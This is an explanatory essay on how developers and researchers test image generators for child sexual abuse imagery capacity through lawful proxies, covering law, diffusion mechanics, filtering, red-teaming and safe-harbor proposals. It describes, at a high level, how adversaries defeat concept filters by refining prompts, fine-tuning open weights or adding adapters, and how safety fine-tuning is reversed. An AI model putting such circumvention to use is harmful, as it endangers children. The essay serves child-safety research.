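# Whether proxy tests reveal an image generator's capacity for child abuse imagery

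## Why generators are tested with proxies

An image generator is a program that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Some people use these programs to make child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is imagery of sexually explicit conduct involving a person under 18, including AI-generated imagery where the law covers it. Developers, regulators and the websites that host models all have reason to find out whether a given generator can produce CSAM. They could test for almost any other content by asking the generator for it and looking at the result, but asking for CSAM may be a crime. Zewe notes in the MIT News article *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* that a tester's good intentions make no difference in the United States.

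Testers therefore use proxies. They request lawful images, such as those of adult subjects or clothed children, and infer from the results whether the model could produce child abuse imagery, which they never generate. People working on the problem disagree about how reliable that inference is.

The problem has grown quickly, though the figures don't show exactly how much. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the US reporting hotline, received 67,000 reports of AI-generated CSAM in 2024 and more than 1.5 million in 2025, according to Zewe. *Position*, a paper by Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) from Carnegie Mellon University and the child-safety nonprofit Thorn, compares more than 440,000 reports in the first half of 2025 with only 7,000 in 2023–2024, so the size of the increase depends on which baseline is used. In Britain, the Internet Watch Foundation,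 a hotline that finds and removes such material, reported 26,385% more AI-generated abuse videos in 2025 than in 2024, according to *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, a paper by Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute and MIT. That is about 265 times as many, which suggests that the 2024 count was small. US platforms must also report CSAM once they become aware of it, so NCMEC's total can rise either because there is more CSAM or because platforms look harder for it.

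### What the law forbids

One of the two federal provisions that matter most to a tester in the United States is the definition of child pornography, the older statutory term for CSAM. The U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter* includes computer-generated images of sexually explicit conduct that are "indistinguishable" from images of a real minor, and images altered so that an identifiable minor appears to take part. An image is indistinguishable if an ordinary viewer would conclude that it shows an actual minor. Drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings do not meet that test.

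Congress adopted the wording after the Supreme Court struck down a broader ban in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). That ban, passed in 1996, covered any image that "appears to be" of a minor in such conduct. Earlier cases had placed child pornography outside the First Amendment because making it abuses real children, and the Court found that this reason did not apply to images made without real children. Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which substituted the narrower "indistinguishable" and created a separate offense based on obscenity.

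That offense falls under the other provision, the U.S. Code's *Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children*, which covers anyone who knowingly produces an obscene visual depiction of any kind, including a cartoon, that shows a minor in sexually explicit conduct. The minor need not exist. Under US law, a work is obscene if it appeals to prurient interest by community standards, is patently offensive, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Mai and colleagues point out that applying these criteria requires a judgment about context, which nobody can make from the image alone.

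In August 2026 Lee (2026), writing for the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, held that the government could not use the statute to prosecute a man for possessing obscene AI-generated material at home when no real child appeared in it. The ruling offers testers little protection. It rests on the privacy of the home, and the opinion, as reprinted in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), describes the question before the court as narrow. The appeal did not cover the charge of producing the images, which remained in place. A company that prompts a model on its own servers is producing images, and doing so outside a home.

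Kale and colleagues state without qualification that prompting a model for CSAM is illegal in the United States, but the statutes and case law are slightly less clear. *Free Speech Coalition* still protects material that involves no actual child and is not obscene, so it is somewhat unclear how far the "indistinguishable" clause reaches when the child is wholly invented. A tester cannot rely on that uncertainty, because nobody knows before the image appears whether it will resemble a real child or whether a jury would call it obscene. According to Mai and colleagues, the United States also has no exemption for people who test AI systems.

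England and Wales reach the same practical result more directly. The Protection of Children Act 1978 forbids indecent photographs of children, and Parliament extended it in 1994 to "pseudo-photographs", images that appear to be photographs, however they were made. In a legal news article on Mondaq, the solicitor Vicky Lankester says that the law draws no meaningful distinction between a real photograph of a child, an AI image based on a real child and an AI image of a child who never existed. Daniel Jackson, another solicitor in the article, adds that the courts have not yet directly tested the last case. A separate 2009 statute covers images that do not look photographic. Parliament has also created a defense for authorized testers, but it was not yet in operation when Mai and colleagues wrote.

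Kale and colleagues set out who is allowed to do what, mainly from a US standpoint. The second row of their scheme includes hashes, which are digital fingerprints that let a platform recognize a known image without holding a copy of it.

| | General public | AI developers and providers | Reporting hotlines | Law enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access CSAM | No | No, with narrow exceptions | Yes | Yes |
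| Access hashes of known CSAM | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train a model on CSAM | No | No, with narrow exceptions | Yes | Yes |
| Generate CSAM | No | No | No | Yes |

As the last row shows, developers are not allowed to generate abuse imagery to test their models, although they build the models and have the skill to examine them. Hotlines lawfully hold abuse imagery and may train detection software on it, but they are not allowed to run a generator to find out whether it can produce such imagery. Only law enforcement is allowed to do so, and Kale and colleagues observe that police forces may lack the budget or the technical expertise. Exposure to the material can also traumatize the people who look at it, which would be a reason to keep using substitutes for most testing even if the law changed.

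### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Whether a tester can learn anything from a proxy depends on how the generator works. Most of the generators at issue are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by a prompt. Their two main components are a text encoder and a denoising network. The text encoder converts the prompt into lists of numbers that represent the meaning of its words in context. The denoising network uses those numbers to estimate which part of a noisy image is noise.

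The network learns this from a very large collection of captioned pictures. During training, software takes a picture *x*₀, draws random noise *ε* of the same size, and mixes the two:

*x*ₜ = √*a*ₜ · *x*₀ + √(1 − *a*ₜ) · *ε*

The number *a*ₜ sets how much of the picture remains in the mixture, from almost all of it when *a*ₜ is near 1 to almost none when it is near 0. The network receives the mixture *x*ₜ, the step *t* and the encoded caption, and outputs an estimate of the noise *ε*. The training procedure measures the squared difference between the estimate and the true noise, then adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce it. After many repetitions with different pictures and amounts of noise, the network's estimates depend heavily on the caption. If the caption mentions a dog, the estimated noise includes whatever would make the blurred shape look less like a dog.

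To generate a new picture, the software runs this process in reverse, starting from pure noise. At each step, the network uses the prompt to estimate the noise, and the software subtracts part of that estimate. Generation typically takes some tens of steps. Early steps tend to settle the layout, and later ones fill in detail. Most systems also strengthen the prompt's influence by making two estimates at each step, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerating the difference between them. Many run the whole process on a compressed version of the image, which another component expands into pixels at the end.

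The finished model is a set of numbers, with no list of the pictures it can produce for an inspector to read. The starting noise differs from run to run, so the same prompt gives different pictures, and a tester has to generate many to estimate how often something appears. A prompt may also fail to produce a concept that the denoising network could depict under another description, so one unsuccessful request is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

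A concept here is any property that an image either shows or does not show, such as "contains a child" or "someone wears glasses". Because the prompt reaches the network as numbers, a user can ask for two concepts together even if no training picture contained both. When a model produces a combination that never appeared in its training data, this is called compositional generalization. If generators do this reliably, removing every abuse image from the training data would not settle whether a model can produce CSAM. Kale and colleagues worry that a model might combine what it learned from adult pornography with what it learned from innocent pictures of children. They also note that investigators have found CSAM in datasets used to train popular models, so a developer cannot always assume that the training data is free of abuse images.

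### Two kinds of proxy test

An ingredient test checks separately whether a model can depict each concept in the target. A tester might request ordinary pictures of clothed children and, in a different session, pictures of nude adults. Both requests are lawful in the jurisdictions described above, and the tester never combines them. If the model depicts both, the tester knows it has the ingredients but can only infer that it could combine them.

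A substitute-combination test checks whether a model can put two concepts in one image, using a pair whose combination is harmless. Kale and colleagues did this with hair color and eyeglasses. They trained small generators on photographs of blond people without glasses and of people with glasses who were not blond, then looked for blond people wearing glasses among the outputs. Such a test can provide evidence about whether a generator combines concepts at all, but applying the result to abuse imagery requires assuming that the generator would handle an illegal combination as it does the harmless one.

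A model *fails* a proxy test if it produces the proxy content and *passes* if it does not. This reverses the usual meaning of the terms because the tester hopes the model lacks the ability being tested. An ingredient test scores each concept separately, so a model that can depict children but not nudity fails on the first and passes on the second.

Outsiders can seldom tell which test, if any, a developer ran. Kale and colleagues report that some developers test proxy concepts while others avoid the area altogether. They also read the public documentation for 14 widely used image and video generators. Nine had a model card or system card, in which a developer describes a model and its evaluations. Only two of the nine, both for versions of OpenAI's video generator Sora, had sections that explicitly discussed child safety and CSAM. Missing documentation does not prove that safeguards are missing,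 as Kale and colleagues acknowledge, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge the basis for a general assurance of safety.

Zewe describes an alternative, Gaussian probing, that requires neither proxies nor illegal output. Researchers at MIT, Boston University and Thorn developed it for LoRA adapters, the small add-on files that specialize a generator for some purpose. They feed random data into the model with the adapter attached, record how the internal layers respond, and stop before any image forms. In a test against adapters already known to produce CSAM, the method identified the CSAM adapters with 100 percent accuracy, a strong result for hosting sites that want to screen uploads. However, the method detects that someone has specialized a model, and the researchers do not yet know whether it can detect a harmful ability in an unadapted base model. Proxies remain the usual way to test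 base models.

### The model, the service and the modified copy

A test result means little unless the reader knows whether the tester used a model or a service. Mai and colleagues define the model as the trained network and a service as something a company runs and users reach through a website or an app. A service adds safeguards around the model, including filters that block certain prompts before the model runs and filters that withhold certain images after it has made them.

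When a tester sends a proxy request to a public service and gets no image back, the model may be unable to draw the picture, or it may have drawn it and a filter may have blocked it. A user cannot tell which happened. A developer can find out by switching the filters off and testing the model directly, but that test does not show what customers can obtain. A model's capacity is what it can produce under some input or modification. What a service releases also depends on its safeguards, which a company can strengthen without changing the model's capacity.

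Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it without the developer's filters and alter it, usually by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a small set of images. Mai and colleagues note that a LoRA adapter takes only a few images and consumer hardware to make, and that people share adapters separately from the models they modify. They cite a count of 35,000 adapters on public hosting sites that could generate non-consensual images of individuals. A model might therefore pass an ingredient test at release because its developer kept a concept out of the training data, then fail the same test after someone else adds the concept. A general model and an adapter may also be able to produce illegal images together when neither can do so alone.

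In English law, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 created an offense for "CSA image generators". According to Mai and colleagues, it covers programs made with the intention of producing CSAM, not every program capable of it. A finding that a general-purpose model can produce CSAM would therefore not by itself make the model unlawful, though it might well change a developer's decision to release it.

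The difference between the released model and its altered copies matters in practice because most AI-generated abuse material currently comes from open-source models, according to Kale and colleagues. A proxy test on the released model gives some evidence of what it can do before anyone alters it. To learn what an altered copy could do, a tester has to alter one, using lawful images, and test again.

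## The view that separate abilities imply the combined one

Some people in child safety consider it enough to test the abilities separately. They hold that a generator that can depict a child and can depict a nude adult should be presumed able to combine the two. Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, attributes this rule to Thorn.

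Thorn's published wording is more careful. In a footnote to *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), guidelines drawn up with several AI companies, the nonprofits Thorn and All Tech Is Human give the two checks as one option for testers who have to stay within the law. They write that if a model readily does both and also shows strong compositional generalization, this "may indicate" that it would readily produce CSAM as well. They add that researchers are still working out when and how models combine concepts.

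The published version therefore adds a condition, and the footnote gives no procedure for checking it. The published version also concerns propensity, meaning how readily a model produces something, whereas Mithani's concerns whether the model can produce it at all. Mithani's bolder version is the one a tester can apply with two lawful requests, and there is a good case for it.

### The argument and its weakest premise

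1. The model can depict children, and it can depict nude adults.
2. Models of this kind combine concepts that they learned separately.
3. Nothing in the model blocks this particular combination.

Testers should therefore presume that the model can produce the target.

An ingredient test establishes the first premise directly. The third is harder to prove because it is a claim that something is absent, but current research supports it. Kale and colleagues list selective blocking as an open problem. Developers would like a generator that can depict children and can depict adult sexual content but cannot combine them, and the existing approaches all have drawbacks. Some researchers keep sensitive data in a separate store that a developer can disconnect, but this requires software to sort the images reliably, and some, such as children's medical pictures, are hard to sort. Developers can also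 fine-tune a finished model to refuse certain requests, but users of open models can easily reverse the change. A developer who says that a model contains a lasting block of this kind should have to show evidence.

The argument depends mostly on the premise that models combine concepts. Ingredient tests don't show whether a model can combine the pair in question, and a private developer could not lawfully test that directly. The evidence for the premise comes from experiments with other pairs, such as the blond hair and eyeglasses described above, and from ordinary use. People value image generators because they produce new pictures, including combinations absent from their training data.

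The conclusion is only a presumption, so the premise can have exceptions as long as such models usually combine what they know. A developer who thinks a particular model is an exception has to explain why it can combine concepts in general but not these two. The conclusion could also be true for a different reason, because a model whose training data contained undetected abuse images may have learned to produce such images directly.

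The case is stronger still because offenders will try far more inputs than any tester, and a model that combined the two concepts only rarely would still have the capacity.

### What follows for testers and developers

If the argument is sound, testing the separate abilities is enough, and nobody has to request, view or store anything illegal. This appeals even to specialists. David Rust-Smith, a machine learning engineer at Thorn, told Mithani that the organization would do more adversarial testing itself if it could, but holds back because it cannot tell which parts are legally risky.

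The argument also suggests that a developer can prevent the combined ability by keeping the model from learning one of the two concepts, which makes the first premise false. Stopping the model from combining concepts at all would ruin it, and developers have no dependable way to block a single combination.

Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommend that developers of open-source models make their best efforts to keep images of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content, and to avoid training any one model on both. They recommend that developers of models that make people look younger leave out adult sexual content altogether.

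The recommendation was originally stricter. Thorn's *Reducing the Risk of Synthetic Content*, a comment submitted to the US standards agency NIST while the guidelines were in draft, applied the separation to both open and closed models. It recommended that developers aim at "eliminating the possibility" of sexual content that contains children. The final text covers only open-source models and drops that aim. The documents do not explain the change, although developers of closed models can use filters instead.

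The same guidelines put models that cannot produce CSAM in Category 1 and models that can in Category 2. Category 2 is divided into models that produce it when explicitly prompted (2a), inadvertently (2b) or because someone optimized them for it (2c). Under the guidelines, companies should not host a 2a or 2b model until they have added mitigations. If they cannot fix the model itself, they should offer it only through their own servers, where filters apply and nobody can download it. They should never host a 2c model. Under the bolder rule, any model that can depict both children and nude adults goes into Category 2 without further testing.

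### What the companies report

Eleven companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI, have signed up to the Safety by Design principles. The relevant principle commits them to "addressing the risk" of having depictions of children alongside adult sexual content in training data for images, video and audio. It also covers closed models, but does not specify what companies must do. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* goes further by committing the company to separating the two kinds of material.

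*Safety by Design*, Thorn's annual progress report (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), collects the companies' accounts of what they had done by April 2025, which Thorn did not verify. Only Metaphysic, which builds generative models for film studios, describes separating sexual content from depictions of children. It says its sexual-content detector is about 95 percent accurate and its age-estimation tools are generally less accurate. The 95 percent figure does not show how many of the detector's errors are sexual images it missed.

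Other companies describe removing all sexual content, which has the same effect if the filter works and avoids having to estimate ages. Mistral AI reports removing all nudity from its image data, although it relies on another company for image generation. Anthropic had begun to filter adult material from images collected from the web, and it too released no image generator in the period. Stability AI's *Annual Integrity Transparency Report* says that the company filters training data with classifiers for sexual and other unsuitable content. Runway, a video-generation company that is not among the eleven, says its approach closely follows the principles. *Our Approach to Child Safety* (McDowell, 2026) says that Runway screens its data to avoid training on sexual content involving minors or adults.

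The progress report's entries for Google, Meta and OpenAI describe removing CSAM and, for Google and OpenAI, other illegal or harmful material. They do not say whether lawful adult content stays in the training data. Removing only CSAM would leave both adult content and ordinary images of children in place. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a review of the program's first year, warns that removing CSAM from training data "isn't enough" and calls on more companies to guard against models combining the two concepts.

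The commitments are voluntary. In December 2025 Thorn and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a further protocol, which Thorn (2025) describes as an expansion of Safety by Design. A member of Parliament asked whether the government would make the protocol's recommendations mandatory for all AI developers. In the answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister pointed to the existing ban on CSAM, online services' duties to find and remove it, and further legislation.

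### Why presume the worst

The case for presuming that a model has the capacity also rests on how much harm each kind of mistake could do. If the presumption is wrong, the developer may filter the training data more heavily than necessary or refuse to let people download the model, leaving lawful users with a somewhat less useful product. Wrongly presuming that the model is safe may give offenders a means of producing abuse imagery, including imagery of real children. If the model is open-weight, the developer cannot recall copies already downloaded.

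Releasing a model that can produce this imagery does much more harm than needlessly restricting one that can't, so even a modest suspicion justifies restricting a model. If the first harm were 100 times the second, for example, a developer should presume capacity whenever its probability exceeded about 1 percent. People will disagree about the true ratio, but few would put the two harms close together.

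Thorn and All Tech Is Human concede that overly aggressive cleaning of training data could weaken a model's other abilities. They also warn that what counts as pornography depends heavily on context, and that a crude definition can worsen discrimination against marginalized groups. These risks are reasons to filter carefully and to check what else the filter removes.

Precaution justifies treating a model as capable of producing CSAM while the question remains open, but it does not make the model any more likely to have that capacity. A developer who restricts a model on this basis has made a reasonable decision under uncertainty, but should not report having found that the model can produce CSAM.

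### A design rule more than a measurement

The ingredient test is a weak way to compare models. A general-purpose generator that can depict both children and nude adults fails by definition, and one trained on a broad, unfiltered collection of web images can be expected to depict both. Because all such models get the same result, a regulator with 50 failing models could not use the test to decide which to examine first. The test does not distinguish a model that produces the target only when explicitly asked from one that produces it by accident, which is the difference between categories 2a and 2b. A safeguard that makes the ingredients harder to combine but leaves both in place does not change the result either.

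Defenders of the rule can accept all this, because its main use is to guide what developers build. Thorn and All Tech Is Human suggest that developers of open-source models should state in the model card whether the training data mixes adult and child imagery and, if so, why they chose to combine them. Developers can answer that without generating any images. A fire code that bans storing fuel beside a furnace works similarly, because an inspector can order the fuel moved without estimating the chance of a fire.

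Used this way, the ingredient test checks the developer's filtering. If a company says it removed sexual content from the training data and the model still produces nude adults on request, either the filter let too much through or the model learned the concept some other way. The test separates models that have both ingredients from models that lack one, which is the distinction that matters for a design rule.

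This defense works only if removing an ingredient lowers the risk, and there is some doubt about how much it does. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani of preliminary results in which a model could still combine a concept with others after researchers had filtered out most of the training images of that concept. Other people can also put back what a developer removed. AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* cautions that checks on base models before release cannot fully prevent misuse, particularly of open-weight models. The Safety by Design guidelines claim only that separation makes misuse and harmful fine-tuning more difficult.

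Thorn does not accept separation as a substitute for testing. Metaphysic told Thorn that it had put data curation first and that adversarial testing was not urgent because it controlled its data. Portnoff (2024) marked the company's testing commitment as "not started" in *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report*. By the following year's report, Metaphysic had run two trial exercises, but Portnoff and Simpson still listed consistent testing as something it had yet to do.

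## The view that a proxy can expose a weak safeguard but not clear a model

On one view, a proxy test can show that a safeguard is too weak but not that a model is safe. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for this view in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. Kale and colleagues and Mai and colleagues share many of their doubts, but neither group says outright that passing a proxy test cannot show that a model is safe.

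Creţu and colleagues studied concept filtering, which removes images of a chosen concept from the training data so that the model does not learn it. They filtered out images of children, trained models on the remaining images and tested whether those models could still depict a child wearing glasses. Glasses stand in for sexual conduct because pictures of them raise no ethical concern and because, like nudity, they can change how recognizable a person is and whether a viewer takes that person for a child.

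### The security game

Cryptographers often define security as a game in which an attacker pursues a precisely stated aim, and they call a system secure if the attacker almost never wins. Creţu and colleagues built a similar game for image generators. The attacker, whom they call the adversary, wants abuse imagery, and the developer wants to prevent it. Each round has four steps:

1. The adversary modifies the model or leaves it alone.
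2. The adversary's strategy supplies a prompt and the random noise from which the picture starts.
3. The model produces an image.
4. A judge decides whether the image has the properties the adversary wanted.

The adversary wins the round if the judge says yes. Each adversary combines one way of modifying the model with one strategy for choosing inputs, and its chance of winning measures how insecure the model is against that combination. The same model can do well against a casual user who types obvious requests and badly against someone who refines each prompt based on the last result.

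Someone who uses a closed model through a website can usually choose only the prompt, unless the company sells fine-tuning as a service. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can also choose the noise and modify the model freely.

An adversary may want something narrower than the legal definition of CSAM, such as only photorealistic images or the likeness of a particular child. The judge then has to check for those properties as well. In the experiments, human raters acted as the judge and looked for a child wearing glasses.

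### Why no test covers every case

Ideally, no adversary could ever win, but Creţu and colleagues explain that nobody can currently establish this for a given model. The theory of what image generators can do is too immature for a mathematical proof, and a complete test would have to try every prompt with every possible starting noise. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ ten-word prompts. Making one image for each would take more than 10²³ years at a billion images a second, and the tester would have to repeat this for every starting noise and every way of modifying the model.

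Random sampling, which inspectors in other fields use to deal with large numbers, works poorly here because offenders do not choose their inputs at random. They look for inputs that work and tell each other about them. A random sample of a million prompts could easily miss one that succeeds every time, so the sample's success rate would greatly understate what a determined user could do.

Creţu and colleagues therefore propose a more modest requirement. The developer picks a long period, such as 20 years, and asks whether a specified adversary would need at least that long to succeed. This includes the time to modify the model and to generate and judge images until one meets the adversary's aim. For a closed model, the number of images needed would have to be very large. For an open-weight model, the modification would have to take about as much effort as training a model from scratch, but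 existing methods take far less.

A tester can check this requirement only against the specified adversary. To claim that the model is safe, the tester would also have to settle what counts as success, how much difficulty would stop real offenders, which strategies to try, and whether the proxy resembles the target.

### What counts as success

The game assumes that a judge can tell whether an image meets the adversary's aim, but Creţu and colleagues' raters did not always agree on whether a picture showed a child wearing glasses. The raters gave their confidence on a seven-point scale, and the researchers counted a picture as a success if the rater was at least slightly confident. A stricter threshold would have made every model look safer.

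Sexual conduct is harder to judge than glasses, even for experienced people. For *The Challenges of Identifying and Classifying Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Kloess, Woodhams and colleagues, 2017), an experienced researcher and four employees of a UK police force sorted more than a thousand real images by whether each was indecent and whether it showed a child. They had considerable agreement but also considerable disagreement. An authorized tester allowed to generate the target imagery would face the same difficulty, so it isn't unique to proxies.

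Creţu and colleagues conclude that preventing CSAM in absolute terms may not be a decidable goal. They would instead aim to stop models from producing images that offenders would find useful, so that offenders are no longer drawn to the models. Testing this requires knowing what offenders look for, so Creţu and colleagues call for new studies of the generated images in offenders' collections.

A model that could produce only crude pictures, or only pictures of older teenagers, might meet the new standard and still produce illegal material, because an image's legality does not depend on whether it satisfies an offender. A crude picture of a recognizable child can also do that child serious harm.

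### How much difficulty is enough

Creţu and colleagues reject, for CSAM, the assumption behind most product testing that an ordinary user gives up after a while. Offenders are already breaking the law, already use sophisticated means to trade material, and can share the cost of computing. They may also be willing to spend several days generating images, since that may seem less risky to them than obtaining real abuse imagery. If a service limits the number of requests per user, they can open more accounts.

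The researchers measured difficulty by the number of attempts needed for one success. They argue that if a handful of attempts is enough, the defense is inadequate, because anyone can make that many. In their own tests, a dozen attempts at most were enough. A large number would not show that the defense is adequate, because some offenders could make that many attempts and nobody knows when they would give up.

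The asymmetry extends only in part from the number of attempts to the choice of proxy. Suppose a filtered model depicts a child wearing glasses. The filter was meant to leave the model unable to depict children, so it has failed. A tester can conclude this without assuming anything about sexual content, and an ordinary picture of a child would have shown the same thing.

To conclude that the model could also produce CSAM, one must assume that it would combine children with sexual conduct roughly as readily as it combines them with glasses. Creţu and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and acknowledge that CSAM is more complex than their proxy and that they cannot lawfully test it. Their conclusion that filtering gives closed models limited protection, and open-weight models none, depends partly on this assumption. Failing a proxy test is therefore strong evidence that the safeguard is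 weak, but weaker evidence that the model can produce CSAM.

### Which strategies to try

A test result holds only for the strategies the tester tried. Creţu and colleagues want research on which strategies to try first and how to measure what share of possible attacks a test covers. Without such a measure, two developers can both report that their model passed, even if one tried 50 obvious prompts and the other spent months testing.

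Developers also have limited knowledge of what offenders do. Many use red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Kale and colleagues warn that red teamers' prompts may not reflect how offenders behave, and that a fixed set of test prompts soon goes out of date as offenders find new methods. They point out that companies that run generators can see real attempts at misuse on their own platforms, and urge them to share what they learn with one another and with outside testers. Companies may have little incentive to share this information with outsiders.

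Another problem is that, according to Kale and colleagues, most assessments look at one model at a time and few consider how offenders move between platforms. A test that uses only written prompts also doesn't cover editing existing images. Mai and colleagues cite research suggesting that editing can restore an ability that researchers thought they had erased from a model.

Even with the same harmless concepts, the result can depend on the tester's method. Kale and colleagues distinguish propensity from capability. They measured propensity with a fixed way of generating images, and capability by steering the generator in stages toward the combination of concepts. Their small generators combined hair color and glasses far more often when steered. The comparison is inexact because one experiment used blond hair and the other black, but it shows why a low rate under one method is poor evidence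 that the capacity is absent.

### Whether findings from a proxy transfer

Mai and colleagues consider it an open research problem whether proxy findings transfer to real threats. They imagine a team that has built a tool for detecting models specialized in CSAM but cannot lawfully test it on such models. The team instead uses substitutes, such as models specialized in adult nudity or in ordinary pictures of children. The tool does well, and the team wants to know whether it can learn anything reliable from this result before giving the tool to people with the authority to test it properly.

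Results from a proxy might not carry over to the illegal content for two reasons. The model's parameters may represent that content differently from the substitutes, and offenders may customize models in ways the substitutes do not reproduce. Mai and colleagues warn that researchers could then overstate their results or miss important ways a tool fails. Their example concerns a detector, but both reasons also apply to testing a generator. A base model may represent the target differently from a harmless combination, and fine-tuning it on lawful images may not reproduce what an offender would do.

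They want researchers to identify when proxy findings carry over to real material and to understand the cases in which they don't. They also propose that authorized organizations repeat proxy-based procedures on real material under the English testing defense, which is not yet in operation. If the two sets of results closely agreed, outside researchers would have reason to trust that proxy for similar models and tools. A mismatch would be just as useful, because researchers would learn which proxies to abandon.

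Until then, researchers have to choose proxies by argument. Creţu and colleagues observe that covering everything relevant to offenders is difficult for the same reason as defining success, because the tester has to know what offenders want. More complex proxies might be more realistic, but a small research model may be unable to draw a complex scene even without a filter. If it then failed to draw the scene after filtering, the failure would not show whether the filter had worked. Testing such proxies may also require larger training datasets, which raises the cost of the research.

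### Whether any test could reassure anyone

One objection to this view is that if a model can fail a test but never really pass it, regulators have nothing to require and developers have less reason to pay for testing. Kale and colleagues doubt that current tests are exhaustive, but they still write that child safety demands strong guarantees, and they want lawmakers to require child-safety risk assessments before companies deploy AI systems.

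No finite test can guarantee that a model is unable to produce CSAM. This is especially true of open-weight models, because Creţu and colleagues found that fine-tuning could add a concept the model had never seen in training. But a test can support a limited statement, for example that a skilled team with full access to the model spent six months on a stated list of methods and did not succeed. Similarly, people trust ciphers partly because experts have tried for years to break them and failed. A regulator could require testers to make a minimum effort and publish the methods they tried. Someone would still have to decide how much effort is enough, and the test result can't settle that because it depends on how much risk is acceptable.

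Proxy tests can also compare safeguards without clearing any model. Creţu and colleagues trained filtered and unfiltered models the same way, so differences between them would reflect the filter. A developer could compare two filters this way and keep the better one, even if neither is good enough alone.

Some passes are also much stronger evidence than others. Creţu and colleagues describe an earlier model whose developers removed all images of people from the training data and afterwards could not get it to depict anyone. CSAM always depicts a person, so a model that truly cannot depict people cannot produce it. The same reasoning applies to a model that cannot depict children, provided the tester counts drawings and partial views as depictions. Neither inference requires an assumption about how the model combines concepts. A model's failure to draw a child wearing glasses is weaker evidence,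 because the model may simply be bad at drawing glasses.

Even here, the tester has tried only some prompts, and someone may later train an open-weight model to produce what it could not before. The assurance also requires a generator that cannot depict people, which Creţu and colleagues note is far less general than any commercial or open model now in use.

Evidence can also come from outside the test. Kale and colleagues suggest measuring indirectly how well safeguards work by tracing AI-generated abuse imagery in circulation back to the models that made it. If the imagery was repeatedly traced to a model that had passed its tests, the tests had missed something.

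## The view that only authorised direct testing settles the matter

On this view, testers use proxies only because the law prevents them from testing directly. The way to find out whether a model can produce CSAM is to get legal permission, ask the model for it under controlled conditions and look at the output. If nobody knows how well proxies predict that result, governments could let a small number of vetted people do the direct test.

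One argument for this view is that testers, unlike offenders, cannot request the material itself. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Mithani that red teamers work "with one hand tied behind their backs" and know that their adversaries do not. An offender can see which request came closest to succeeding and refine it, while a tester using a proxy learns only how to obtain the proxy. A developer who adjusts a safeguard using adult content cannot check that it also stops child abuse imagery.

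The rest of the case concerns how to tell whether a proxy works. A proxy is useful if models that fail it can usually produce the target and models that pass it usually cannot. The only way to find out how often that holds is to test some models both ways. Adding more proxies doesn't help, because proxies can agree with each other and still be wrong about the target. Medicine had the same problem in the 1980s, when doctors gave many heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because irregular heartbeats predicted death. When researchers counted deaths in a trial, patients on two of the drugs died more often than patients on a placebo.

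This argument requires some direct tests, but not a direct test of every model, so it is more moderate than rejecting proxies outright and easier to defend. Suppose authorised testers ran both kinds of test on 40 models and found that 3 of the 10 that passed the proxy could still produce the target. Everyone else would then know roughly how far to trust a pass on similar models. Mai and colleagues propose repeating proxy procedures on real material for the same purpose.

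### What companies told researchers

Pfefferkorn, Shelby Grossman and colleagues interviewed 52 people about AI-generated CSAM between June 2024 and February 2025. A main finding, according to Stanford's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, is that legal risk is hindering red teaming for CSAM at mainstream companies that build AI models. Pfefferkorn told Hendrix (2026), in *The Policy Implications of Grok's 'Mass Digital Undressing Spree'*, that this is because employees do not want to go to prison for doing their jobs, and companies fear both prosecution and bad publicity.

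The finding rests on a small number of people, so it can show that the fear exists but not how many companies share it. Eight of the 52 interviewees in *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) worked for online platforms, including AI companies. Most of the others were people such as charity workers, academics, police officers and trainers for schools. The researchers could not get interviews with firms that sell red-teaming services.

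Companies also have an interest in blaming the law for tests they did not run. But Thorn, which has no image generator to defend, told Mithani about similar difficulties. When one of its models performs poorly, its engineers have to wait for feedback from partners who are allowed to store and review CSAM.

Few companies say publicly what they do instead. Stability AI reports that it red teams with adult sexual content as a proxy to assess a model's ability to generate CSAM. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mithani that in-house experts red team for child sexual exploitation material, but the company did not describe its method. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation and abuse*, the US ban makes it harder to test and validate safeguards.

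### Proposals in the United States

Pfefferkorn's preferred remedy is a federal safe harbor, a law that would protect testers from prosecution if they met stated conditions. It would cover only red teaming of models for CSAM. Pfefferkorn recommends a concise bill like the REPORT Act of 2024, which made companies keep CSAM reports for longer and passed the Senate by unanimous consent. A safe harbor might be harder to pass. Pfefferkorn told Mithani there was a feeling on Capitol Hill that making testing safer for AI companies would help large technology firms that ought to be punished.

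The Justice Department could act without Congress by publishing a "comfort letter" that protects red teaming. It did something similar in 2022, when it adopted a policy against charging good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) quotes the department's definition of such research, which requires the work to be carried out in a way designed to avoid harm. That requirement would be harder for testers of image generators to meet than for security researchers, because a successful test creates an illegal image. A letter for CSAM testing would need its own rules for handling that image.

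A president could also protect testers by executive order. But a later administration could withdraw an order or a letter at any time, and President Trump revoked President Biden's orders on AI within days of taking office. Individual companies could negotiate private agreements with the Justice Department, though Pfefferkorn doubts this would work for a whole industry.

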